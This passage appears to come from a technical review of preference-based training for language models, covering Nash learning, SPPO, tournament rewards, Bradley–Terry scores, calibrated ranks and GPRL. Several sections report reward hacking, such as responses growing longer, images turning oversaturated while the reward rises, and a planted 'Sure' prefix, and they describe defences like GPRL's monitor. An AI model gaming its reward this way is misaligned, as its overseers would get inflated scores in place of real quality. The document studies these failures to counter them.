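Ratings from 1 to 5 don't solve this problem either. The step from 1 to 2 may be a much bigger improvement than the step from 4 to 5, so the average of several ratings has no clear meaning. The same is true of the fractional scores a model judge might give to advice about the brother's loan.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the labelled value of replacing it was 6.34. In another, the better response explained the term "nuclear family" somewhat more formally, and the labelled value was 0.13. An ordinary comparison would record one win for the better response in each pair.

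A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the same preferences as wins and losses. Some advantage was to be expected, since the first model had trained on the quantity it was predicting, but the result does suggest that the payments contain consistent information that the wins and losses lack. The payments may not measure what a developer should care about, because nobody actually paid and the method assumes that the value of an improvement is proportional to the money someone would give for it.

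### Responses do not fall into a few classes

Thousands of different solutions to a maths problem can end in the same number, and a program can treat them as one answer. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) does this for maths and multiple-choice questions, grouping responses by their final answers and ignoring the reasoning. The paper covers only such domains because an algorithm can decide whether two answers in them are equivalent.

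Outside them, the grouping gets harder even for factual questions. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is either "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction". Both are right, but a model is much more likely to write the common phrase. A question asking for an example of a noble gas has seven correct answers, some with several spellings. The probability of a response therefore depends on how common its wording is as well as whether it is correct.

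One can try to group responses by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, study how many such groups a language model can produce. Nobody knows the number in advance, and small samples undercount it. Under a simple statistical model in which a few groups are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten responses will probably miss at least one group if there are more than four. Some questions in their tests had far more, up to 722 acceptable categories of answer.

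Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. One of their formulas, which McCabe and colleagues adapt, is

estimated number of groups = k · n / (n − f₁),

where n is the number of responses, k is the number of groups observed and f₁ is the number of groups observed exactly once. If ten responses fall into six groups, four of which appear once, the estimate is 6 × 10/6 = 10. But if every response is in a group of its own, then f₁ = n and the formula divides by zero. A thousand different letters of advice about a brother's loan could easily do this. McCabe and colleagues switch to another estimator in that case, based on how strongly the responses imply one another.

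For preferences, even perfect grouping by meaning would not be enough, because two responses can be merged in the sum only if they have the same chance of beating each rival. Two correct answers meet this condition if the judge cares only about correctness. But if two letters both say "don't lend him the money" and one is kind while the other is contemptuous, their chances differ, and merging them would discard the difference in tone that the judge was supposed to assess.

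This doesn't stop anyone from estimating the expected preference, because sampling works however many responses are possible. It causes trouble when a training method needs the normalising factor Z, which had just two terms for right-or-wrong rewards. Matrenok and colleagues show that if every response has a score r, one doesn't need to classify the responses at all:

Z = the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses.

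So Z depends only on how the scores are distributed, but the exponential gives enormous weight to rare high scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1, most of Z comes from scores about ten standard deviations above the mean. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Estimating the mean score with a standard error of 0.1 would take only 100.

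The proposed remedy replaces each score with the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1) exactly. If the higher-scoring response always wins and ties are rare, the share is also the response's expected preference against the starting model. As with the previous difficulty, the drawback is that a narrow win now counts the same as a huge one.

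### Nobody has the answer key

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the true objective for summaries and creative writing as a quality function that no program can compute. Developers instead use a reward model, a model judge or a rubric (a list of criteria). According to the paper, these substitutes have biases, their competence limits what the trained model can learn, and scoring each response takes extra computation.

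Estimates of expected preferences have two sources of error: the sampling of responses and the verdicts on them. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. If a new, randomly chosen person judged each pair, errors from individual tastes would average out too, and the lack of an answer key would only mean collecting more judgments. A substitute judge's errors may not average out. Suppose two models are equally good, but a judge's bias adds five percentage points to the first model's win rate. With 100 pairs, the standard error is also about five points, so the bias is hard to see. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about half a point, but the estimate will be close to 55% instead of the correct 50%.

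Asking people every time is rarely practical. A panel of doctors could not grade 96,000 medical responses in 14 hours, but Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that one of their model judges could do it in about that time on a single high-end processor.

Errors are also harder to recognise without an answer key. Shapira and colleagues note that a program that checks maths is faulty if it rewards wrong answers, and someone should fix it. But a reward model that favours flattery may have learned correctly from people who like flattery. Without an independent standard, we can't tell from the rewards alone whether the model or the people's judgement is at fault.

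### Graded and subjective tasks

A task is graded if its answers differ in quality by degrees. It is subjective if people who know all the relevant facts would still judge the answers differently. Neither property implies the other. Guessing the distance to a star is graded but not subjective, because a closer guess is better regardless of opinion. Deciding whether a joke is offensive can be subjective without being graded, because there may be only two verdicts and people can still disagree about which is right.

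For all the tasks below, the average score and the win rate can point in opposite directions. They differ in the other respects.

| Task | Trusted scale? | What can someone check? | Would informed people still disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, scored by share of tests passed | Yes | Everything that counts | No |
| Quality of a proof | No | Whether each step is valid | A little, mostly about elegance |
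| Summary | No | Facts, against the source | Somewhat, about what to include |
| Medical advice | No | Many of the facts | Somewhat, about tone and acceptable risk |
| Poem | No | Form, such as metre | Widely |
| Ethical advice | No | Facts the advice relies on | Widely |

Code scored by tests is the only task here that avoids the problem with classes, because we can group programs by how many tests they pass. The quality of a proof is mostly a matter of degree. Mathematicians would usually agree that a proof with a small, repairable gap is better than one with a false central claim, but they have no agreed number for how much better. Askell and colleagues call summarization a defining example of a ranked task, because no summary is "correct" but one of any two is usually better than the other.

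Plesner and colleagues call tasks like medical advice "semi-verifiable". A rubric might include a criterion that the response tells a patient with chest pain to seek emergency care, and give it a large weight. But they write that deciding whether a response meets a criterion is itself a judgement call, and that a perfect verifier is unattainable. Someone also has to choose the weights, so the rubric provides a scale but no evidence that it is the right one.

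A better judge helps less with poems and ethical advice. An expert reader can catch a broken metre or a false premise, but cannot discover the correct ranking if well-informed people rank the answers differently. The preference probability is still well defined, but it depends on whose preferences count. Askell and colleagues similarly call the general aims of being helpful, honest and harmless at least somewhat subjective, though honesty less so, and say that views of what is harmful vary across people and cultures.

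The form of the labels matters as well as the subject. Askell and colleagues tested models on several ethics datasets and classed most of them as binary because each item had one of two labels. One of these datasets asks whether an action is morally acceptable, a question that is easy to score with a yes-or-no label even when people disagree about the answer. They classed another dataset as ranked because it asks which of two situations is more pleasant. On the ranked tasks, including summaries, models trained to tell better responses from worse ones did much better than models trained only to imitate good ones. The two kinds of models differed little on the binary tasks.

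## How do training methods estimate it by sampling and comparing?

Estimating an expected preference takes the least computation when each training step uses a single comparison, as Munos and colleagues do in Nash learning. A preference model (a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer) compares the response y with one response y′ from a second policy π′, and the training signal is P(y ≻ y′) − ½.

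This estimate is unbiased because P(y ≻ y′), averaged over random opponents y′, equals P(y ≻ π′), the value an ideal training step would use. Subtracting ½ does not change the average step. A policy's probabilities must add up to one, so rewarding every response equally has no net effect. The subtraction does reduce noise, because without it, training would raise the probability of even a bad response whenever the model sampled it.

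The remaining noise can be large. In the three-response example from the first section, response B is exactly average, with an expected preference of 0.50 against the starting model. In a single step, B meets A with probability 0.1, another B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.4, so the signal is −0.4, 0 or +0.1. These signals average to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If a person gave a win-or-lose verdict instead of a probability, the signal would be +½ or −½, and the same precision would take about 12 times as many comparisons.

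### Choosing the opponent

Nash learning aims for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The choice of opponent affects whether training reaches it. A model that always trains against its starting point learns only to beat that one opponent. If people's preferences are cyclic, so that policy A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, a model that trains against itself may drift from A to C, then to B, and back to A.

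Nash-MD (for "mirror descent") uses an opponent between the current model and the starting model. For each response, it raises the current model's probability to the power 1 − w and the starting model's probability to the power w, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to one. In the first section's example, the starting model wrote A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the retrained model with probabilities 0.8, 0.001 and 0.199. With w = 0.25, the opponent writes A 66% of the time, B 0.7% and C 33%.

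Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy in their method approaches the equilibrium of a game that includes a KL penalty. After T steps, the KL divergence between the policy and the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight on the penalty. Many older methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all the policies produced during training, so a developer would have to store them all. The proof assumes exact expected preferences and a program that can set each response's probability directly.

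A real language model also can't sample from this mixture exactly, because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses. The experiments instead mix the two models' next-token probabilities at each step. This gives a somewhat different opponent, and the paper leaves studying the difference to future work.

On a summarisation task judged by another language model, Nash-MD with w = 0.125 beat self-play 59% of the time and training against the starting model 84% of the time. With w = 0.25, it only matched self-play. The team did not tune the methods separately and presents the results as an illustration, not as proof that one method is better.

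### Comparing five responses with each other

A training program can reduce the noise by comparing each response with several opponents before each update. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) sample K = 5 responses to each prompt from the current model. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimates the preference probability for every pair. Their method, SPPO, then averages each response's probabilities to estimate its expected preference against the current policy, written P̂.

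The average includes a comparison of the response with itself, which counts as ½. Suppose a response beats the other four with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Its average against them is 0.75, but SPPO records (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5)/5 = 0.70. A response that is certain to beat the other four gets 0.9, and one that is certain to lose to them gets 0.1. In general,

P̂ = ½ + ((K − 1)/K) · (average against the others − ½).

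So the self-comparison pulls every estimate towards one half, by a fifth of the distance when K = 5 and half when K = 2. This doesn't change the order of the responses, but it makes the training targets smaller.

The target for each response is

log(new probability / old probability) = η · (P̂ − ½),

where η sets the size of the step and corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formulas. Training minimises the squared distance from this target. A response with P̂ = ½ should keep its probability, while one with P̂ = 0.9 should become more likely.

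### The normalising factor

The ½ in SPPO's target stands in for a quantity that is expensive to compute. In theory, the update should be

new probability of y = old probability of y · exp(η · P(y ≻ π)) / Z,

where π is the current policy and Z is the normalising factor. Taking logarithms gives a target of η · P(y ≻ π) − log Z, so SPPO in effect replaces log Z with η/2.

Z had only two terms with right-or-wrong rewards, but with general preferences each response can have its own expected preference, and Z is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π)) over everything the model might write. The trainer could estimate Z by sampling B further responses and comparing each with the original K, which takes about K × B comparisons. With K = 5 and B = 100, that is 500 comparisons per prompt, or 30 million for the 60,000 prompts in the SPPO experiments. Comparing only the original five responses with each other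 takes 10 comparisons per prompt, or 600,000 in total.

DPO and similar methods avoid computing log Z by training on pairs of responses. Subtracting the rejected response's target from the preferred one's cancels log Z. But this sets a target only for the gap between the two responses, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Wu and colleagues wanted a separate target for each response, so they needed a value for log Z.

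Their constant is exact in the limit if an independent coin flip decides the winner of each pair. Every response then wins about half its comparisons, so every exponential is about exp(η/2), and so is Z. But this also makes all responses equally good, so there is nothing for training to improve.

Now suppose that preferences are noiseless and transitive, with no ties. A response's expected preference is then the share of the model's output that it beats, so Matrenok and colleagues' formula for such shares applies, with η in place of 1/β:

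Z = (exp(η) − 1)/η.

The table compares log Z with SPPO's constant. The last column shows log Z divided by η, which is the expected preference a response must exceed for the exact update to make it more likely.

| η | log Z for a consistent ranking | SPPO's constant, η/2 | Expected preference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 993 | 500 | 0.993 |

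At η = 10, the exact update would raise the probability of only the top 23% of responses. SPPO's targets would raise the probability of the top half, and the target probabilities would add up to about 15 instead of 1, so no model can meet them all at once.

In an appendix to the SPPO paper, Wu and colleagues derive the same formula and note that log Z is close to η at η = 1,000, the value in their experiments. They used η/2 for log Z anyway, partly because their work was motivated by evidence that human preferences are inconsistent. They also argue that the constant is only a baseline and need not be exact. This is a good argument for small steps on responses drawn directly from the current model, since changing the constant pushes every response equally, which leaves the model unchanged. But they trained on only the best and worst of each five responses, so the constant does affect the result.

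In that setting, the inexact constant η/2 may even work better. The best of five responses can score at most 0.9, which is below the 0.993 needed in the last row, so training with the value of log Z for a consistent ranking would push both the best and the worst response down. Training with η/2 pushes the best up and the worst down.

### Did the extra comparisons help?

SPPO's scores are now of historical interest because they come from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 2024 benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo judges this benchmark by comparing a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. Three rounds of SPPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for longer responses, from 17.1% to 28.5%. A public model trained with three rounds of DPO using the same preference model reached 26.4%.

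Wu and colleagues also tested whether estimating P̂ from fewer responses made a difference.

| Responses used for P̂ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 28.26% | 28.22% | 1,961 |
| K = 5 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 |

The length-controlled scores are almost equal, and the higher raw score for K = 5 came with longer answers. The paper concludes that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimate. However, both versions first generated five responses and used PairRM to pick the best and worst. The K = 2 version then calculated its targets from those two alone. The test therefore shows that a rough target is good enough once the trainer has found a good and a bad response, but it doesn't show that generating only two responses would work as well as generating five. The self-comparison also made the targets smaller for K = 2, since a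 response that is certain to win gets 0.75 instead of 0.9.

### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Five responses make 10 pairs, eight make 28 and sixteen make 120. Judges may favour whichever response they read first, so careful trainers present each pair in both orders, which takes 56 calls to the judge for eight responses. Marking the same eight responses against an answer key takes only eight checks.

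With all 28 pairs, each response's win rate comes from seven verdicts. The estimate is still rough, with a standard error of about 0.5/√7 = 0.19 for an average response, compared with 0.5 for a single verdict. Each pair is worth one point in total, so the group's mean win rate is always exactly ½. GRPO subtracts this mean, which leaves the win rate minus ½, the signal needed for training.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on groups of eight pictures, scoring each picture by its win rate against the other seven. They wanted to avoid what they call "illusory advantage", a problem with scoring pictures individually. If four pictures score 3.80, 3.81, 3.82 and 3.83, GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation and gives them the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so differences that may be noise drive training. When they trained with individual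 scores, the reward kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark or oversaturated.

The generator scored 69.5 with win rates as the reward, and 63.6 in the best run with individual scores, on a benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts. The team built the benchmark itself, and the two runs used different judge models, so the comparison format may not explain the whole gain.

Win rates don't remove the amplification, either. If a judge must pick a winner every time, eight almost identical pictures can still have win rates spread from 0 to 1. Win rates help only if the judge compares two responses more reliably than it scores them separately. Some evidence suggests that separate scores can be very unreliable. In *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model judge repeatedly scored the same attempts at an example task, and its scores for one attempt varied about as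 much as its scores for different attempts.

### Making fewer comparisons

Pairing responses at random can reduce the number of judge calls. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for role-playing chatbots. Eight responses make four pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes eight calls, the same as scoring each response once. If the verdict changes with the order, the method drops both responses from the update. Otherwise, the winner gets a positive reward, which is smaller for longer responses, and the loser gets a negative one.

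This is close to Nash learning's estimate from a single opponent and is noisy in the same way. The second-best response of eight has a one-in-seven chance of being compared with the best one and penalised. Cao and colleagues report better role-playing than with GRPO, and 30% more distinct clusters of meaning among responses to the same prompt. They also gave a bonus to responses that differed from the others, which probably accounts for much of the extra variety.

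Another option is to compare every response with a common reference. *ArenaRL*, which trains agents on tasks such as travel planning, tests a version of this. One of the eight attempts is an "anchor", which the model writes by always choosing its most probable next token, and the judge compares the other seven with it. This takes seven comparisons but gives little information about how those seven rank against each other. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method, Writing-Zero, that compares responses with random references and records only a positive or negative result for each. They consider this too coarse.

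Their preferred method adds a knockout tournament. The seven anchor comparisons produce a provisional ranking, which seeds the tournament so that strong attempts don't meet in the first round. Seven more matches decide the winner. The judge sees every pair in both orders, so each comparison in the table takes two calls. The win rates are against reference answers from strong commercial models.

| Format for eight attempts | Comparisons | Average win rate after training |
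|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (attempts with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout scored within half a percentage point of the full set of comparisons while using half as many. It scored higher on two of the five kinds of travel task, which suggests that differences of a few points on a single task are partly noise.

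### What ranks and tournaments measure

*ArenaRL* turns the final ranking into rewards with the formula

reward = 1 − rank/(N − 1),

where the best of N attempts has rank 0. With eight attempts, the rewards run from 1 to 0 in equal steps. If the judge's verdicts are consistent, these are exactly the win rates that comparing all the pairs would have given. After GRPO's normalisation, every group gets the same eight advantages: ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. No group is ever silent, as a group of eight failures would be in maths. But a group of nearly equal attempts also pushes the model as hard as a group with one excellent attempt and seven bad ones.

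Tournament points can differ from win rates even if the judge never makes a mistake. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write long research reports. In one version, eight reports enter a randomly drawn knockout and earn a point for each win. The best report always wins three matches. The second-best wins until it meets the best, which happens in the first round with probability 1/7, in the second with probability 2/7 and in the final with probability 4/7. Its average is therefore (0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/7 = 1.43 points, or 48% of the maximum, although it would win 86% of its matches if every report met every other. Repeating the tournament makes the points less noisy, but they converge on a score that favours the best report much more strongly than the expected preference does.

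This may be useful for training, but the results are inconclusive. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks, after one and two passes through the training data. The hours are for the first pass.

| Reward from | Judge calls per prompt | Hours | Score after one pass | Score after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores (mean of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
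| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |

Running more knockouts did not reliably help. Three knockouts gave the best result after one pass and the worst after two, while the result with four went from 46.3 to 55.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, so with swings this large it is hard to tell which setting is best. The number of calls is also a poor guide to the time needed. A single knockout used fewer calls than individual scoring but took five times as long, probably because each call involves reading two long reports and later rounds have to wait for earlier ones.

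### Do comparisons train better models than scores?

Yang and colleagues report that their best tournament, which used groups of four, scored 55.1. That is 4.5 points above all-pairs comparison, which they call the strongest baseline. But after two passes, GDPO, which scores each report separately on several criteria, had reached 50.7, slightly above the 50.6 for all pairs. So individual scores can match exhaustive comparison, at least when the method keeps the criteria apart. The same model supplied the training rewards and judged the final reports, so it is unclear whether another judge would find the same gains.

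The gap in *ArenaRL* is much larger. With groups of 16, its seeded knockout reached a win rate of 41.8% on the travel tasks, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with individual scores. But some of the gain may come from extra information, because the knockout judge saw each agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, while the GRPO judge saw only the answer. The results carry over to human judgement to some extent, since people agreed with the model judges on 73.9% of the outcomes checked.

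Reading the whole attempt also lets a judge take individual steps into account with fewer calls. Comparing eight ten-step attempts separately at every step would take 280 comparisons, or 560 calls if the judge saw each pair in both orders. The steps also might not correspond, because one agent may be booking a train while another is still looking for a hotel.

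## Can one score per response replace the comparisons?

Because a reward model scores each response separately, eight responses take eight calls instead of 28 comparisons, and a hundred take a hundred instead of 4,950. To turn scores back into preference probabilities, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))),

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Equal scores give a probability of ½, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. *TODO* (2024), a paper on preference data that include ties, also writes the model in terms of strengths. If two competitors have strengths λ₁ and λ₂, the first wins with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). The score is the logarithm of the strength.

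Under this model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the three-response example from the first section, A beats B with odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 1.5 to 1, so the model implies that A beats C with odds of 13.5 to 1. This is a probability of 0.93, which matches the table and can be calculated without comparing A with C directly.

Developers fit a reward model to people's choices by minimising the average of −log P(winner ≻ loser), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences. Training on each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 if the winner already leads by 1 and 0.73 if it trails by 1.

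Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. A score of 3.8 has no meaning by itself, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that getting a probability that a response is correct requires a separate calibration step.

If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, we can compute any expected preference from the scores, much as we could from the marks when there was an answer key. To add a new opponent, we need to score only its responses.

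### Cycles and the choice of training pairs

One score per response cannot represent a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Such cycles can appear when a dataset mixes people with different priorities. A single score can also fail without a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 69% of the time, but people might choose A 55% or 95% of the time.

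When the assumption fails, the fitted scores depend on which responses people compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. The table shows the best-fitting scores for three sets of training data, with unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn responses.

| Shares of A, B and C in the training data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
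| 45%, 45%, 10% | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0 | +0.45 | −0.45 |

People's preferences are the same in every row, but B ranks last in the second row and first in the third. In the second row, the fitted model predicts that A beats C 61% of the time, but the true figure is 20%.

Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores still give every response the correct expected preference against the policy that wrote the training responses. As one response's score changes, the fit changes at a rate proportional to the response's true expected preference minus its fitted one. This rate is zero at the best fit, so the two must be equal. In the second row, A's expected preference is 0.605 by either calculation, because the errors against B and C cancel.

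A single score can give the right average against one opponent, even if the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. But training moves the model away from that opponent. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers must fit a new reward model after each round of training and data collection. Developers could keep a preference model that takes both responses as input, because the chance that a person prefers y to y′ doesn't depend on how the pair was chosen. With limited data, though, this model will also be less accurate on pairs unlike those it was trained on.

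### When the scores are exactly right

In an earlier example, a model with the higher average score lost most of its comparisons. Munos and colleagues give a three-response example where this happens even though preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

| Response | Strength | Score (log of strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | 9 | 2.20 |
| Middling | 2 | 0.69 |

An unconstrained model would always write the strong response, which has the highest score and the highest win rate. But suppose the model must write the weak response exactly twice as often as the strong one. It could write the weak response two-thirds of the time and the strong one a third of the time, for an average score of 2.20/3 = 0.73. Or it could always write the middling response, for a score of 0.69.

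The first policy has the higher average, but the second wins more often. The middling response beats the weak one with probability 2/3 and the strong one with probability 2/11, so its expected preference is

⅔ · ⅔ + ⅓ · 2/11 = 50/99, or about 0.505.

A strong KL penalty has a similar effect to this constraint, because it keeps the proportions of different responses close to those of the starting model. The margin here is tiny, but it can be much larger. With strengths of 1, 160,000 and 20, the mixed policy has an average score of 4.0 and the middling response scores 3.0, yet the middling response wins 63% of the time. The two measures can disagree this much because scores have no upper limit, while win rates can't exceed 100%.

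Scores that rank individual responses correctly don't guarantee a consistent ranking of policies, either. In another example from Munos and colleagues, each response is a number and the higher number always wins. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7, so all three average 5. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

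### Replacing scores with ranks

If the goal is to beat a known opponent, one can convert each score into a win rate against that opponent before training. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define a response's "calibrated reward" as

C(x, y) = the share of the reference model's responses with a lower score than y, plus half the share with an equal score.

The reference model is usually the model before training. C is the response's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, and is nearly the same as the share that Matrenok and colleagues use to simplify the normalising factor. Both equal the response's expected preference against the reference model if the judge always picks the higher-scoring response.

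C depends only on the order of the scores, so the distances between them need not mean anything. But C treats a higher score as a certain win, which can distort the average. In the first section's example, responses A, B and C have calibrated rewards of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.20, but expected preferences among people of 0.87, 0.50 and 0.41. Training on ranks would treat B as better than average, although people consider it exactly average. When the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, averaging the predicted probabilities over the same sample would avoid this error.

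Balashankar and colleagues estimate C from 100 reference responses to each prompt. By their bound, that is enough for every estimate for a prompt to be within 0.14 of the true value, with 95% confidence. The scoring happens once, before training, and took about 29% of the total training time.

They also checked how far raw scores are from ranks. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, picked 10 test prompts at random, and scored 100 reference responses to each. If the scores were calibrated in their sense, a plot of score against rank would follow a straight diagonal line. The plot deviated substantially for most prompts, and the size of the deviation varied between prompts. An extra point of raw score may therefore move a response past many others on one prompt and few on another. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require evenly spread scores, so this doesn't show that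 the reward model misjudged people's preferences.

Training on ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a similar one on summarisation. A larger reward model, which matched human labels on 76–78% of pairs, determined the wins.

Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibration reduces reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. They added "Sure" to the start of the preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, then tested reward models on pairs where the worse response began with "Sure". The calibrated models were more accurate. But under their own theory, exact calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so the ranking step alone can't explain the higher accuracy. The difference presumably comes from how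 they trained the calibrated models.

### Several numbers per response

A model can represent cycles and still read each response only once if it gives each response more than one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which describes each response by one or more pairs of numbers (a, b). With a single pair, the log-odds that response i beats response j are

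s(i, j) = aᵢ · bⱼ − bᵢ · aⱼ.

If b is 1 for every response, s is aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If b varies, preferences can form a cycle. When each response's pair (a, b) is drawn as an arrow of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from arrow i to arrow j. With three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next around the circle with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 0.70. A larger weight on the comparison makes the preferences stronger.

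The full model adds up several such comparisons, with weights that can depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that k pairs of numbers per response are enough to reproduce any table of log-odds among k responses. In practice they use one to four pairs. Swapping the two responses exactly reverses the sign of s, so the model only needs to compare them in one order.

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on four datasets of cyclic preferences, which they built from ratings of honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 50–63%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or 67%. Because the researchers constructed these cycles deliberately, the test doesn't show how often real preferences contain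 them. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the General Preference Model's design raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

A better preference model did not clearly produce a better language model. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with SPPO, using each type of model to supply the preferences. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0.

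| Preferences from | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 40.01% | 42.12% | 2,136 |
| General Preference Model, 2B | 36.06% | 45.61% | 2,498 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 42.55% | 40.92% | 1,948 |
| General Preference Model, 8B | 39.45% | 41.64% | 2,385 |

The paper emphasises the higher raw win rates. But the responses also became much longer, and the length-controlled scores dropped by three to four points.

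### Keeping training from exploiting the score

Length is a common target of reward hacking. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains how this kind of hacking can start. If many of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, a reward model may learn to reward those traits even where they are irrelevant. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) addresses this by calculating a new weight for each training pair and retraining the reward model.

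Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, instead change how training uses the preferences. They argue that a single score combines helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style, so training can raise the total by improving whichever quality the score is most sensitive to while the others get worse. Their method, GPRL, uses a General Preference Model with three pairs of numbers per response, which they call dimensions. For each prompt, it works as follows:

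1. The language model writes eight responses.
2. In each dimension, GPRL compares every response with the other seven and averages the results.
3. It divides each dimension's averages by their standard deviation, so that all three dimensions have the same spread.
4. It adds up the three results and uses the total as the advantage in GRPO.

Step 3 stops one dimension from dominating the total, which protects against exploiting that dimension. But it also counts a trivial difference the same as a large one, so the total no longer estimates an expected preference. Suppose there are just two responses, scored on three dimensions. The first wins by 0.8 in one dimension and loses by 0.05 in each of the other two, so its log-odds of winning are 0.7 and people prefer it about two-thirds of the time. After step 3, each dimension counts as +1 or −1, so the first response gets 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and training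 makes it less likely.

GPRL also monitors for reward hacking. At each step, it calculates each dimension's share of the total variance between responses and uses a KL divergence to measure how far the shares have moved from their starting values. If the divergence exceeds 0.2, GPRL reduces the weight of dimensions whose share has grown, increases the weight of the others, and strengthens the KL penalty on the language model. The monitor can't detect a flaw that the preference model doesn't represent in any dimension.

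### What caused the gain?

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% after three passes through the prompts, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Umer and colleagues also tested versions of GPRL with parts changed or removed.

| Method, using 8B reward or preference models | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
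|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley–Terry score | 41.92% | 1,893 |
| GPRL, one dimension | 44.21% | 1,738 |
| GPRL, two dimensions | 51.86% | 1,671 |
| GPRL, three dimensions | 56.51% | 1,600 |
| GPRL, six dimensions | 55.74% | 1,648 |
| Three dimensions, one shared standard deviation | 52.34% | 2,104 |
| Three dimensions, no monitor | 52.84% | 1,742 |

The ability to represent cycles probably explains little of the gain. The one-dimensional version can already represent a cycle, as the three arrows show, but it scored only about two points above the baseline.

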